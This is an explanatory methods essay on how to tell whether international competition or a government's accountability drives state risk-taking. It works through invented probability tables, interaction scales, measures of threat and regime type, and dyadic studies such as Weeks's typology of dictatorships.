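# How to separate systemic pressure from regime effects in state risk-taking

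## The two explanations and the quantities that separate them

Governments sometimes choose an option that could end in disaster because a rival is gaining on them. Scholars of international relations have two main explanations for such choices. The first is that a threatening or fast-advancing rival pushes any government to act in ways it would otherwise avoid. The second is that the choice depends on the government itself, especially on whether anybody at home can punish a leader whose gamble fails. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits both explanations, because an American oil embargo was putting pressure on the country and military officers held great power over its policy. We cannot determine from that case alone how much each factor contributed.

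Systemic pressure is the incentive to act that comes from a state's external situation, whatever its form of government. A regime effect is the difference that the form of government makes to a state's behaviour when the external situation stays the same. Risk-taking means choosing an option with a real chance of serious loss when a safer option is available. Spending more or moving faster than a rival does not by itself count as risk-taking.

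### Competition and accountability

The best-known statement of the first explanation is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In Waltz's account, competition pushes very different governments towards similar behaviour, because states have no government above them and each must see to its own survival. He compared states to firms in a market. A firm that ignores its costs loses ground to firms that watch theirs, until it copies them or closes. States seldom disappear, but one that lags behind loses security and influence, and the others imitate whichever state is doing best, especially in arms. Waltz also thought that dealing with other states makes a state's conduct less eccentric. Soviet leaders, for example, began by scorning diplomatic convention but were practising it within a few years.

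Waltz claimed only that competition tends to make states behave alike, and he accepted that a full account of any single decision also needs domestic causes. States that behave alike need not be reckless, since competition might equally make them all careful. To explain grave risks, one has to add to Waltz's claim that falling behind can be so dangerous that the cautious option stops looking safe. The stronger override claim is that under enough systemic pressure, the difference between regimes becomes negligible.

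Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) formalized the accountability argument in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. In their model, a democratic leader needs the support of a large coalition and keeps it by delivering successful policies. Democratic leaders are therefore more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win and put more resources into the wars they fight. An accountable government in this model may still fight, and spend heavily on fighting, while avoiding wars it would probably lose.

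Accountability does not require democracy. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks argued that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader responsible for foreign policy, and that civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than the officers behind a military junta. A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which no party, army or other body can restrain or remove the leader, and the route to power in such regimes also tends to favour people who are readier to use force. Weeks found that civilian dictatorships with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Regime type therefore classifies governments by who selects the leader and who can remove that leader, and the division that matters for risk may separate some autocracies from others.

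Fear of removal may not make leaders careful. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed why a leader who already expects to lose office over a failing war might escalate it, since the leader has little more to lose and a victory might prevent removal. Kellogg Insight's *Is Democracy Good for Peace* describes a game-theoretic model in which leaders fear both foreign attack and removal at home. In that model, a democratic leader facing re-election runs a greater political risk than a dictator by failing to react aggressively to a foreign threat, although voters also punish a war they consider unnecessary. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, an article in *International Security*, disputes the evidence that democratic leaders choose their wars more carefully.

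These objections bear on how the difference between regimes changes with pressure, as well as on its average size. If a foreign threat gives accountable leaders a special reason to act boldly, the regime gap (the difference in risk-taking between two regime types at a given level of pressure) could narrow as the threat grows, or even change sign. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, found no such pattern among countries involved in Europe between 1816 and 1992. Democracy was associated with risk aversion regardless of strategic context, though states in transition from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with stable governments. This finding comes close to contradicting the override claim, but it is an association in historical data and rests on one indicator of risk.

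### Four chances, two of them visible

In this invented example of the basic difficulty, a regime is constrained if somebody can punish its leader for failure and unconstrained if nobody can. Suppose the figures below are the true chances that each kind of regime would choose a risky option in each situation.

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained regime | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
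| Unconstrained regime | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Regime gap | 10 points | 15 points | |

Suppose an observer has seen only constrained states under low pressure, which make risky choices in 10% of their decisions, and unconstrained states under high pressure, which do so in 55%. These two rates don't determine the rates for the other two combinations. If constrained states under high pressure would also reach 55%, and unconstrained states under low pressure would stay at 10%, then pressure explains the whole 45-percentage-point difference. If the constrained states would instead stay at 10% and the unconstrained states would reach 55%, then regime explains all of it. Observing more cases of the same two kinds would make the estimate of the difference more precise but would not separate the two explanations.

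The condition that fails here is what epidemiologists call positivity. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the requirement that every value of the supposed cause be possible for every kind of case in the comparison. If no constrained regime ever faces high pressure, the data contain no evidence of how one would behave under it, and any statistical estimate for that combination is extrapolation. A comparison of the United States and China in AI has the same problem, because the two differ in both regime and position in the race.

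Filling all four cells does not rule out confounders, which influence both the supposed cause and the outcome and so create a misleading association between them. Wealth might be one, because rich countries are more often democracies and may also have more to lose from a gamble. Pressure is itself a confounder if foreign threats help unconstrained rulers into power. If such rulers instead provoke the threats, pressure is a result of regime type rather than a confounder, and the right choice of controls changes.

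The ideal study would randomly assign regime and pressure to states, as a factorial clinical trial gives different patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Although nobody can do this, Igelström and colleagues recommend describing the imaginary trial that a study is trying to imitate, because the researcher must then name the effect in question and the population it applies to. "Did regime or pressure cause the risk?" does not describe a trial, but it can be replaced with a question that does, such as "How much more often would these states have taken risks, facing the same rival, if nobody could have removed their leaders?"

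### Dividing the 45 points

Even an observer who knows all four chances cannot divide the 45 points in a single correct way, because the split depends on which factor changes first. A constrained regime under low pressure has a 10% chance. If pressure rises first, the chance climbs to 40%, so pressure adds 30 points and removing the constraint adds the remaining 15. If the constraint is removed first, that adds 10 points, and raising the pressure then adds 35. Regime's share of the total is 33% in the first case and 22% in the second.

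The discrepancy of 5 points comes from interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the usual formula for it on the scale of plain differences:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

In this example p is the chance of a risky choice. The first subscript is 1 without a constraint and 0 with one, and the second is 1 under high pressure and 0 under low pressure. The sum p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ is 55 − 20 − 40 + 10 = 5. One can report that regime alone adds 10 points, pressure alone adds 30, and the last 5 appear only when both are present. One can also split the 5 equally and credit regime with 12.5 and pressure with 32.5. The equal split is a convention that no further data could confirm or refute.

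The ambiguity here is only five points, but it can be much larger. Suppose the chance is 10% in three of the cells and 55% only where an unconstrained regime faces high pressure. Whichever factor changes last is then credited with all 45 points. A scholar who blames the regime and one who blames the rivalry would have no real disagreement, since removing either factor would have removed the extra risk. The useful quantities are therefore the separate contrasts inside the table (the regime gap at each level of pressure, and the effect of pressure on each regime), not a percentage of blame.

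### What "pressure overrides regime" can mean

The claim that competition overrides regime type may mean at least three different things. The invented table supports some of them and contradicts another.

The vanishing reading is the override claim defined above, that under high enough pressure constrained and unconstrained regimes take risks about equally often. Testing it requires estimating the regime gap under high pressure. In the example that gap is 15 points, so the vanishing reading is false. A defender could reply that the pressure in the example was not high enough, but this is fair only if they can name the level at which the gap should disappear. Otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

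On the dominance reading, the gap persists but pressure matters more. The table fits this reading, since pressure changes the chance of a risky choice by 30 to 35 points and regime changes it by 10 to 15. But the comparison depends on how far apart the researcher sets "low" and "high" pressure. If the example had compared low pressure with moderate pressure, the effect of pressure might have been 8 points, which would have reversed the ranking even though states behaved exactly the same way. A dominance claim therefore has to state the sizes of the changes in pressure and regime it compares, and preferably use changes that occur in practice. Even if pressure has the larger effect, the effect of regime can still be too large to ignore.

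On the threshold reading, both kinds of regime become too dangerous under high pressure. If the highest tolerable chance of a risky choice is 30%, both regimes exceed it, at 40% and 55%. If the limit is 50%, only the unconstrained regime does. This reading depends on the level of risk in each high-pressure cell, not the gap between them. It may well be the reading that matters to a policymaker, because it would mean that a world of accountable governments in a hard race is still unsafe, and that reducing the pressure is worth the effort whoever is in power. Accountability still helps under this reading, since in the example it prevents 15 gambles in every 100 decisions.

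People often treat evidence for one reading as evidence for another. A historian who shows that a democracy took an appalling risk under threat gives some support to the threshold reading. To test the vanishing reading, someone would also have to work out what an unconstrained regime would have done in the same position.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

In the invented table, higher pressure widens the gap between regimes from 10 to 15 percentage points but narrows it as a ratio. The unconstrained regime gambles twice as often as the constrained one under low pressure, and 1.375 times as often under high pressure.

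Many statistical studies of conflict use a third scale, log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of an event's odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Under low pressure, the odds of a risky choice are 1 to 9 for the constrained regime and 1 to 4 for the unconstrained one. The second figure is 2.25 times the first, so the gap in log-odds is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. Under high pressure, the odds are 2 to 3 and 11 to 9, a ratio of 1.83, so the gap also shrinks on this scale, to 0.61.

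This also happens with real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. On the scale of differences, the two together raised the risk by about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. On the scale of ratios, their joint effect was only 0.78 of the product of their separate effects. In general, if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Reporting that regime and threat "interact" without naming the scale is therefore almost uninformative.

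VanderWeele and Knol advise choosing the scale by the purpose of the analysis. For decisions about where to intervene, they favour differences, because differences show how many cases would change. A doctor with 100 doses of a drug wants to know which group would see more additional cures, and a ratio can point to the wrong group when the groups start from different levels. Percentage points are likewise the right scale for estimating how many gambles constraints on leaders would prevent. Log-odds suit the study of leaders' underlying inclination, where a move from 1% to 2% may reflect as large a change of mind as a move from 34% to 50%. Either scale is defensible, but researchers should choose one before seeing the results, because the same table can show a widening gap on one scale and a narrowing gap on the other.

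Researchers need to define the outcome just as carefully. Suppose each state faces five such decisions, each independent of the others, and the researcher records only whether it gambled at least once. Under low pressure, the chance is 41% for the constrained regime and 67% for the unconstrained one. Under high pressure, the chances are 92% and 98%, so the regime gap now falls from 26 points to 6. A study that codes single decisions and one that codes whole crises or decades could therefore both be correct, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether pressure widens or narrows the gap in percentage points.

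Some findings hold on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls an interaction "removable" if it disappears on some transformed scale of the outcome. An interaction in which the effect changes direction is never removable. If accountable leaders took fewer risks than unaccountable ones under low pressure and more under high pressure, as the electoral argument allows, that would be true in points, ratios and log-odds. Two equal chances are also equal on every scale, so the vanishing reading in its pure form doesn't depend on the scale. In practice, though, nobody can show an exact tie, so the claim becomes that the gap is "negligible", which has to be defined by a number on a particular scale.

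### Ceilings, and gaps that fail to reach significance

When nearly every state takes the risk, the gap between regimes can shrink simply because chances cannot exceed 100%. This is a ceiling effect. Suppose the high-pressure figures were 90% for the constrained regime and 97% for the unconstrained one. The gap would have fallen from 10 percentage points to 7 but grown from 0.81 to 1.28 in log-odds, and the constrained regime would still be choosing the safe option more than three times as often as the other. The smaller percentage-point gap could therefore be mistaken for mild support for the override claim. A floor effect can hide differences in the same way when hardly any state takes the risk and all regimes look equally prudent. A researcher can reduce the problem by picking an outcome that is neither nearly universal nor very rare under the conditions of the study, or by recording how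 large a risk each state took.

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, has this squeezing built in. It adds up each factor's contribution in log-odds, then converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100%. Even if regime contributes the same log-odds everywhere, its effect in percentage points will differ across levels of threat. To let the contribution itself vary, the researcher must include a product term, regime multiplied by pressure. *Compression and Conditional Effects* (Rainey 2015) uses algebra and simulations to show that omitting this term can bias a study, sometimes heavily, towards finding an interaction, and that including it removes most of the bias.

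In the invented table, the regime gap is 10 points under low pressure and 15 under high pressure. A logistic model without a product term, fitted to equal numbers of decisions in the four cells, puts the gap at about 8 and 17 points, which nearly doubles the widening. Adding the product term makes the model reproduce all four cells exactly, but the term's coefficient is negative, at about −0.20. A reader who looks only at that sign would conclude that pressure narrows the regime gap, although the gap between the predicted chances widens in percentage points.

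Sampling error is a further problem. Suppose a study has 40 decisions in each high-pressure cell and happens to observe exactly the true rates, with 16 gambles by constrained regimes and 22 by unconstrained ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from about −7 to +37 points. The gap is "not statistically significant" because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gap of 30 points. It would therefore be wrong to report that regime made no difference under high pressure, because the study has too few cases to show that.

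To support the vanishing reading, a researcher has to decide beforehand what gap would be small enough to ignore, say 5 points either way, and then show that the whole confidence interval fits inside that range. If both regimes gambled 40% of the time, it would take about 740 independent decisions in each cell just to make the interval that narrow. A study needs about 170 decisions in each of two cells for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap under high pressure, and about 2,300 in each of four cells for the same chance of detecting the 5-point change in the gap across pressure levels. There have not been that many grave decisions in history, and those there have been are rarely independent of one another.

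The product term makes the shortage worse. In the online appendix to *Compression and Conditional Effects*, Rainey grants that including the term lowers a study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an interaction that exists, but rejects this as a reason to leave it out, because omitting it raises power at the risk of more false positives. A study of this subject that properly includes the term will therefore probably find it insignificant, whether or not pressure changes the regime gap.

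### Which design estimates which quantity

No single research design can estimate the whole table from data on real states. Each design below aims to estimate one part of it or a related quantity, so two designs can appear to disagree just because they estimate different things. The right-hand column gives the result each design would produce in the invented example if it worked perfectly.

| Design | Quantity it estimates | Answer in the invented example |
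|---|---|---|
| Comparison of pairs of states that face similar threats | Regime gap at a given level of pressure | 10 points (low) or 15 points (high) |
| The same comparison without a control for threat | Total effect of regime, including any threats the regime brings on itself, provided no confounder remains | Depends on how far regime changes the threat |
| Regression with a product of regime and threat | Change in the regime gap as pressure rises | +5 points, or −0.20 in log-odds |
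| Natural experiment: a rival's surprise breakthrough | Effect of pressure on a given regime | 30 points (constrained) or 35 points (unconstrained) |
| Natural experiment: a leader's sudden death or removal | Effect of a new leader while the rival stays the same | At most a part of the regime gap, unless the institutions change too |
| Process tracing: testing rival explanations of one decision against documents | Whether that decision would have been different under another regime or less pressure | No cell; a judgement about one case |
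| Experiment with people in a simulated race | All four cells, for the participants and not for states | 10%, 20%, 40% and 55%, if participants behave as governments do |

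## Measuring pressure, regime type and risk-taking

Before comparing real states, a researcher has to decide how much pressure each government faced, what kind of regime it was and whether it took risks. Scholars can measure each of these in several ways, and the choice can decide the result. *Preparing for War* (Von Hagen-Jamar 2017) used two measures of foreign threat to study military spending between 1816 and 1913. Either measure alone would have suggested that only one kind of regime responds to threat. Autocracies spent more when their rivals were stronger, while democracies showed no clear response. But when states could expect more armed disputes that year, democracies spent more and autocracies did not.

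### Pressure

Many measures of pressure start from militarized disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of military force by one state against another. The Correlates of War project, an academic data collection, lists these disputes from 1816 onwards. Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl used the list to identify "enduring rivals", defined in one version as pairs of states with at least six disputes over at least twenty years. This rule is easy to apply and check, but *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?* (Poast 2020) notes that it leaves out cases of successful deterrence. Two states in an arms race that avoid direct military conflict do not count as rivals, even if they greatly fear each other.

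Dispute counts have a worse flaw for separating pressure from regime, because they include the behaviour that pressure is supposed to explain. If reckless governments start more disputes, they also acquire more rivals, and a researcher will then find that states with many rivals behave recklessly.

Thompson (1995) argued for identifying rivals by the perceptions of decision makers instead. Poast explains that two states are "strategic rivals" if each sees the other as both a competitor in its own league and a military threat, which researchers judge from diplomatic histories and news reports. This approach can include arms races without fighting. It also identifies the pairs most likely to fight. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) found strategic rivals on opposing sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816. Some of that success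 may be due to hindsight, because historians write more about hostility that ended in war. Perceptions can also depend on the regime. For example, a dictator surrounded by flatterers might be quicker than a cabinet to see a competitor as an enemy.

Both kinds of list only record whether a rivalry exists. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, object that tension between rivals rises and falls while such a variable stays the same. One remedy, which von Hagen-Jamar used, is to add up the capabilities of all a state's rivals. The usual index of capabilities combines population, heavy industry, energy use and military strength into a share of the world total. A rival's growth then counts as added pressure even without any threat, which is close to what Waltz had in mind. But the sum depends on which rivals are listed, and the index would miss a breakthrough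 in a new technology.

The number of land borders is a much cruder measure, though it has the advantage that a change of regime rarely alters it. South Korea has one land border and Brazil has ten, yet South Korea faces much greater danger. The number also hardly changes over time, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a government acted differently as a rival advanced.

Artabe and colleagues combined borders with five other signs of danger: rivalries, territorial disputes, a position between two rivals, the military spending of non-allied neighbours and the time since another state last targeted the country. Their statistical model gives more weight to the signs that tend to occur together. A one-unit rise in the score, a little more than its standard deviation, multiplied the odds of being targeted in a dispute by about six. Part of this result arises because past disputes predict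 later ones, and the score includes the time since the last such dispute.

### A threat score built from pairs of states

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, studied 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 in two stages. They first estimated the risks for pairs of states, then combined these into one score for the danger each country faced. In the second stage, they examined how each country responded to that danger.

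The first stage estimates, for each pair of states in each year, the chance of a militarized dispute in which somebody dies. *Forecasting military expenditure* (Böhmelt and Bove, 2014) lists the predictors, which include the time since the pair's last fatal dispute, the distance between the two states, whether they share a border or an alliance, how much they trade, their relative economic size and how democratic each state is.

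The next step combines a country's risks with all its possible opponents into one yearly probability. If the risks are independent of each other, the formula is:

threat = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance of a fatal dispute with one opponent. A country with three possible opponents and risks of 2%, 1% and 0.5% would have a threat score of 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 3.5%.

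The second stage uses this score to explain military spending. Böhmelt and Bove give the equation as:

ln(spending) = α·threat + β·ln(GDP) + γ·ln(foes' spending) + δ·ln(friends' spending) + η·democracy + μ·ln(last year's spending) + ε

Here ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error term, and the Greek letters before the variables are the effects to be estimated. Nordhaus and colleagues found that a rise of one percentage point in threat increased a country's military spending by 3%. They reported in their 2009 working paper, *The Effects of the Security Environment on Military Expenditures*, that this forecast of danger influenced spending more than several factors known only after the event.

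They also found that democracies spent less. Von Hagen-Jamar notes that democracy also reduced spending indirectly in their study, because it made conflict with some states less likely and so reduced the threat. Böhmelt and Bove's results suggest how large the direct effect is. They re-estimated the model for 141 countries, replacing the threat score with the variables used to calculate it. Each extra point on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic states to 10 for the most democratic, was associated with nearly 4% less spending. Across the whole scale, a full democracy spent about half as much as an otherwise similar full autocracy.

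When Böhmelt and Bove added the previous year's spending to the model, the figure fell to 0.3% per point, but this counts only the effect within a single year. Because spending carries over strongly from one year to the next, the yearly effects would eventually add up to about 4% per point, roughly the original figure. The threat and democracy estimates come from different models, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters more.

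The threat score has three weaknesses as a measure of systemic pressure. Artabe and colleagues point out that it measures the risk of conflict regardless of who attacks. A government planning to invade its neighbour may therefore receive a high threat score because of its own intentions.

The score also depends on the country's own regime. If a country became a democracy, its score could change even if its neighbours' armies and intentions stayed the same. Including the country's own regime made sense for Nordhaus and colleagues, who wanted to predict conflict, but it mixes regime into the measure of pressure. A researcher comparing regimes could recalculate the score with every country's own democracy score set to the same value.

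Finally, the score may be better at showing which countries are in danger than when they are in danger. In the appendix to their study, Artabe and colleagues found that countries with higher average scores were more often targeted in disputes, but found no sign that a given country was targeted more often in years when its score was higher. The second estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Still, a researcher comparing one government before and after its rival pulled ahead has little evidence that the score would register the change.

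### Regime type

The Polity scale is the most common measure of democracy in this literature. There are two main alternatives. Boix, Miller and Rosato use a yes-or-no coding that counts a state as democratic only if it has both political competition and wide suffrage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure how large a coalition the leader needs. Von Hagen-Jamar tried all three measures and got substantially the same results, so the choice among them may not matter much for comparing democracies with other states.

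Democracy scales are less useful for judging whether anyone can punish the leader. A dictator who answers to a party committee and one who answers to nobody can both score near the bottom. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz instead sort dictatorships by who controls policy and the choice of leaders: a party, the military, a royal family or one individual. They also built an index of personalism, which rates each dictatorship every year on signs such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and high appointments.

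How Stalin and Mao are classified depends on the scheme. The fixed categories place both the Soviet Union and communist China under party rule, because a single party governed each country throughout. But if the test is whether insiders could restrain or remove the leader, Stalin after the purges of the 1930s and Mao during the Cultural Revolution both look personalist. Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964, does not. A study using the fixed categories would attribute Stalin's 1948 blockade of Berlin to a party regime, while one using a yearly index would probably attribute it to an unconstrained leader. Mao's position also changed during his rule. His colleagues took over much of economic policy after the Great Leap Forward famine, and he later purged many of them.

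Such errors usually shrink the measured gap between regimes. In the invented table, the true gap under low pressure is 10 percentage points. If a quarter of the regimes with each label belong under the other, the measured rates become 12.5% and 17.5%, and the gap falls to 5 points.

The errors are more harmful if they become more common as pressure rises, for example because leaders seize extra power in a crisis while their regimes keep the old label. Suppose the labels are all correct under low pressure but a quarter are wrong under high pressure. The measured gap then falls from 10 points to 7.5, although the true gap grows from 10 to 15. The data would appear to support the override claim only because the labels were outdated.

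A yearly index reduces this problem but has its own limits. The personalism index covers only dictatorships, so researchers cannot use it to compare the United States with China. Polity's separate rating of the limits on a chief executive covers both democracies and autocracies, but it relies on experts' judgements about what happens inside secretive governments. Those experts usually know how the leader behaved abroad. If they infer from a reckless war that nobody could have stopped it, their judgements create part of the measured link between personalism and recklessness.

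### Risk-taking

The militarized disputes a state starts are the most convenient measure of its risk-taking, because the records cover two centuries and nearly every state. But a great power that sends a patrol boat against a weak neighbour starts a dispute at little danger to itself. A researcher can improve the measure by counting only disputes with opponents strong enough to do serious harm. Even then, the measure leaves out gambles that involve no military move, such as leaving a country undefended.

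Seeking nuclear weapons is a more serious step, and it can provoke sanctions or an attack, such as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Yet a government that fears invasion may reasonably think going without the weapons is more dangerous. Few states have tried to build them, and whether a state tries depends partly on its wealth and industry, so differences between regimes are hard to estimate.

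Bueno de Mesquita took a less direct approach. In *The War Trap Revisited* (1985), he made states' attitudes to risk part of a model of when they go to war, and inferred those attitudes from their alliances. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, explains how the score works. For each policy position a state could take, the researcher adds up how much every other state would expect to gain by attacking it. This total is the state's insecurity. The score then compares the state's actual insecurity with the lowest and highest levels it could have chosen. In simplified form:

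risk score = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A state with an insecurity of 3, when it could have chosen anything from 2 to 6, would score 0.25, which is fairly cautious. Usefully, the method can also score states that are not fighting anybody. O'Neill objects that a state may be secure through luck, because the alliances it wanted for other reasons happened to be safe ones. Its score would then not measure its attitude to risk, and researchers would misread any correlation between the score and other variables.

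This objection affects Weitsman and Shambaugh's finding that democracy was associated with risk aversion in Europe regardless of strategic context, since they used Bueno de Mesquita's score. Many European democracies were allied with the United States for the last four decades of the study period, which ended in 1992, and may have looked cautious because they had a powerful protector. Weitsman and Shambaugh did test whether strategic variables altered the link between democracy and risk, but their risk score is based on alliances and is therefore partly strategic itself. They also found that the separate components of democracy had divergent effects on risk preferences, so a single democracy score may combine opposing influences.

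A study of attitudes to risk can also miss the effect of pressure, because a rival's advance may lead governments to take more risks even if they like risk no more than before.

O'Neill argues that it is usually meaningless to call a leader risk-averse in absolute terms. Economists test for risk aversion by asking whether somebody prefers a certain $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, but peace, prestige and defeat have no common unit like dollars. O'Neill instead proposes comparing two leaders who face matching choices. The more risk-averse leader is the one who needs a better chance of success before gambling. This relative measure suits the regime gap, which is itself a difference between regimes.

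The measure closest to the definition of risk-taking is whether a government reduces its safety margin by skipping a test, ignoring a limit or shortening a procedure that it knows makes an action safer. In October 1960, Soviet technicians under pressure to launch a new missile worked on it while it was fully fuelled on the pad. The missile exploded, killing dozens of people, including Marshal Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. The safer option is easy to identify in this case because the crew could have drained the fuel first. In AI, the equivalent would be cutting short the safety tests on a new model.

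Records of such choices are uneven. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not officially acknowledge the truth for decades. If unaccountable governments hide more of their accidents, a count of known cases will make them look safer than they are. Accidents also attract more attention than lucky escapes. O'Neill similarly notes that foreign policy scholars tend to call a decision risky if it failed. They might study Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs as risk-taking, but not the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. To avoid this bias, researchers should rate the danger from what officials knew at the time and include gambles that paid off.

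Military spending is easier to measure than any of these, which helps explain why so much of the evidence about threat and regime concerns budgets. But spending measures effort rather than risk, since a larger army may make a state safer and a small one can be a gamble. *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates* describes how Taiwan's defence budget shrank over two decades while China's grew at double-digit rates, and attributes the decline to Taiwan's transition to democracy, partly because voters wanted the money spent on other things. Judged by its spending, Taiwan looks restrained, though it may have been accepting one of the larger risks in Asia.

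Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, found that becoming a democracy reduced defence spending by about 10% using one statistical method and 20% using another. This drop in spending doesn't show that the new democracies became more careful. Von Hagen-Jamar suggests that autocrats may also spend on the military for reasons unrelated to foreign threats, such as buying their generals' support.

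### Checking that the measures are independent

Researchers have to construct each measure independently of the other two. Pressure, regime and risk-taking may still influence each other, for example if external threats shape domestic institutions, a possibility Weeks raises in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion* (2014). Better measurement cannot remove such an influence, but overlapping measures can produce a correlation where no influence exists.

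| Measures | Question to ask | Example of overlap | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and regime | Would the pressure score change if only the state's own government changed? | The threat score of Nordhaus and colleagues includes each state's own democracy score | Use only facts about rivals and geography |
| Pressure and risk-taking | Do the state's own gambles raise its pressure score? | Disputes that a state started help to put it on a list of enduring rivals | Count only what rivals did, and only before the decision |
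| Regime and risk-taking | Did anyone infer the limits on a leader from the leader's conduct abroad? | Experts rate a leader as unconstrained because of a reckless war | Rate the regime from appointments and removals at home, using people who do not rate the risks |

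## Comparing pairs of states

Much of the statistical evidence on regimes and conflict comes from studies of pairs of states. Researchers can use pairs to compare how different kinds of government treated rivals of similar strength at a similar distance. This comes close to measuring the difference in risk-taking between regimes at a given level of systemic pressure.

### How a dyadic study works

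The researcher first lists every ordered pair of states in every year. Each row, called a directed dyad-year, records what one state did towards another in one year. Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1980 and Iran's conduct towards Iraq that year are therefore separate rows. With 150 states there are 150 × 149 = 22,350 rows per year, and more than a million over fifty years. The outcome is 1 if the first state started a militarized dispute with the second that year and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 in nearly every row.

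The researcher then fits a logistic regression, such as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·regime + β₂·power + β₃·distance + β₄·alliance + β₅·peace years

Here p is the chance that the first state starts a dispute with the second. The regime variable is 1 if the first state has the kind of government under study and 0 if it is a democracy. Power is the two states' relative capabilities, distance is measured between their capitals, and alliance indicates whether they are allies. The model includes peace years, the time since their last dispute, because pairs that fought recently are more likely to fight again.

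Each β is a change in log-odds, so e^β is an odds ratio. If β₁ is 0.83, the odds that such a regime starts a dispute are about 2.3 times those of a democracy with the same power, distance, alliance and peace years. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so if the democracy's probability is 1 in 1,000, the other regime's is about 2.3 in 1,000.

If the democracy's chance were 2%, as it might be between hostile neighbours, the same odds ratio would make the other regime's chance about 4.5%. The gap in percentage points is wider only because of the shape of the logistic curve, since this equation has no interaction term.

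### Weeks's four kinds of dictatorship

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks used this design to compare dictatorships with each other and with democracies between 1946 and 1999. Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether civilians or officers run the regime. A "machine" is a civilian regime whose insiders can punish the leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin. A "junta" is the military equivalent, such as Argentina under the generals who invaded the Falklands. A "boss" is a civilian leader whom insiders can't punish, and a "strongman" is a military leader in the same position. Weeks classed Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea as boss regimes.

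From the argument that civilian insiders restrain leaders better than officers do, Weeks predicted that machines would start no more conflicts than democracies, and that juntas, bosses and strongmen would all start more than machines. The results matched these predictions. A later paper on statistical methods, *Taking Dyads Seriously*, re-ran Weeks's main model and printed the coefficients in its appendix. They convert to these odds ratios:

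| Type | Who runs the regime | Can insiders punish the leader? | Odds of starting a dispute, relative to a democracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilians | Yes | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.89) |
| Junta | Officers | Yes | 1.67 (1.20 to 2.33) |
| Boss | Civilian leader | No | 1.91 (1.42 to 2.58) |
| Strongman | Military leader | No | 2.30 (1.77 to 2.98) |

A strongman's odds were 3.6 times those of a machine, so the largest gap is between two kinds of dictatorship. Accountability seems to have mattered more in civilian regimes, where the odds were three times as high when nobody could punish the leader. In military regimes they were only 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be sampling error, so having to answer to fellow officers may not restrain a leader very much.

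The target's strength is the model's closest measure of systemic pressure. Each additional ten percentage points of the world's military capabilities that a target holds multiplied the odds that another state would start a dispute with it by about 1.9. Sharing a border multiplied the odds by nearly nine, but neighbours have more to quarrel about and can reach each other more easily, so that figure reflects both threat and opportunity.

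### A named rival and a shared danger

A national threat score combines the dangers from all of a state's possible opponents, whereas data on pairs of states keep them separate. In September 1980, for example, Iraq and Turkey both bordered Iran, whose army was in disarray after the revolution. Saddam Hussein invaded, but Turkey's generals, who had seized power ten days earlier, did not. A dyadic study can compare these two decisions directly because the target and the year are the same.

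But Iran's new rulers were also urging Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and they posed no comparable threat to the Turkish government. Capabilities and distance do not capture that difference, so a regression might attribute Iraq's choice to its regime when the choice partly reflected greater danger. Nam Kyu Kim has raised a similar doubt about juntas, since military rule may be more common in countries that already face threats.

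Pair data can also record pressure under the wrong pair of states. If a government responds to one rival by taking risks with another state, it will look as if it acted without pressure. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 because its plan for a war on two fronts required defeating France quickly. The row for Germany and Belgium shows a great power attacking a weak neighbour, but not the French and Russian armies that made the gamble attractive.

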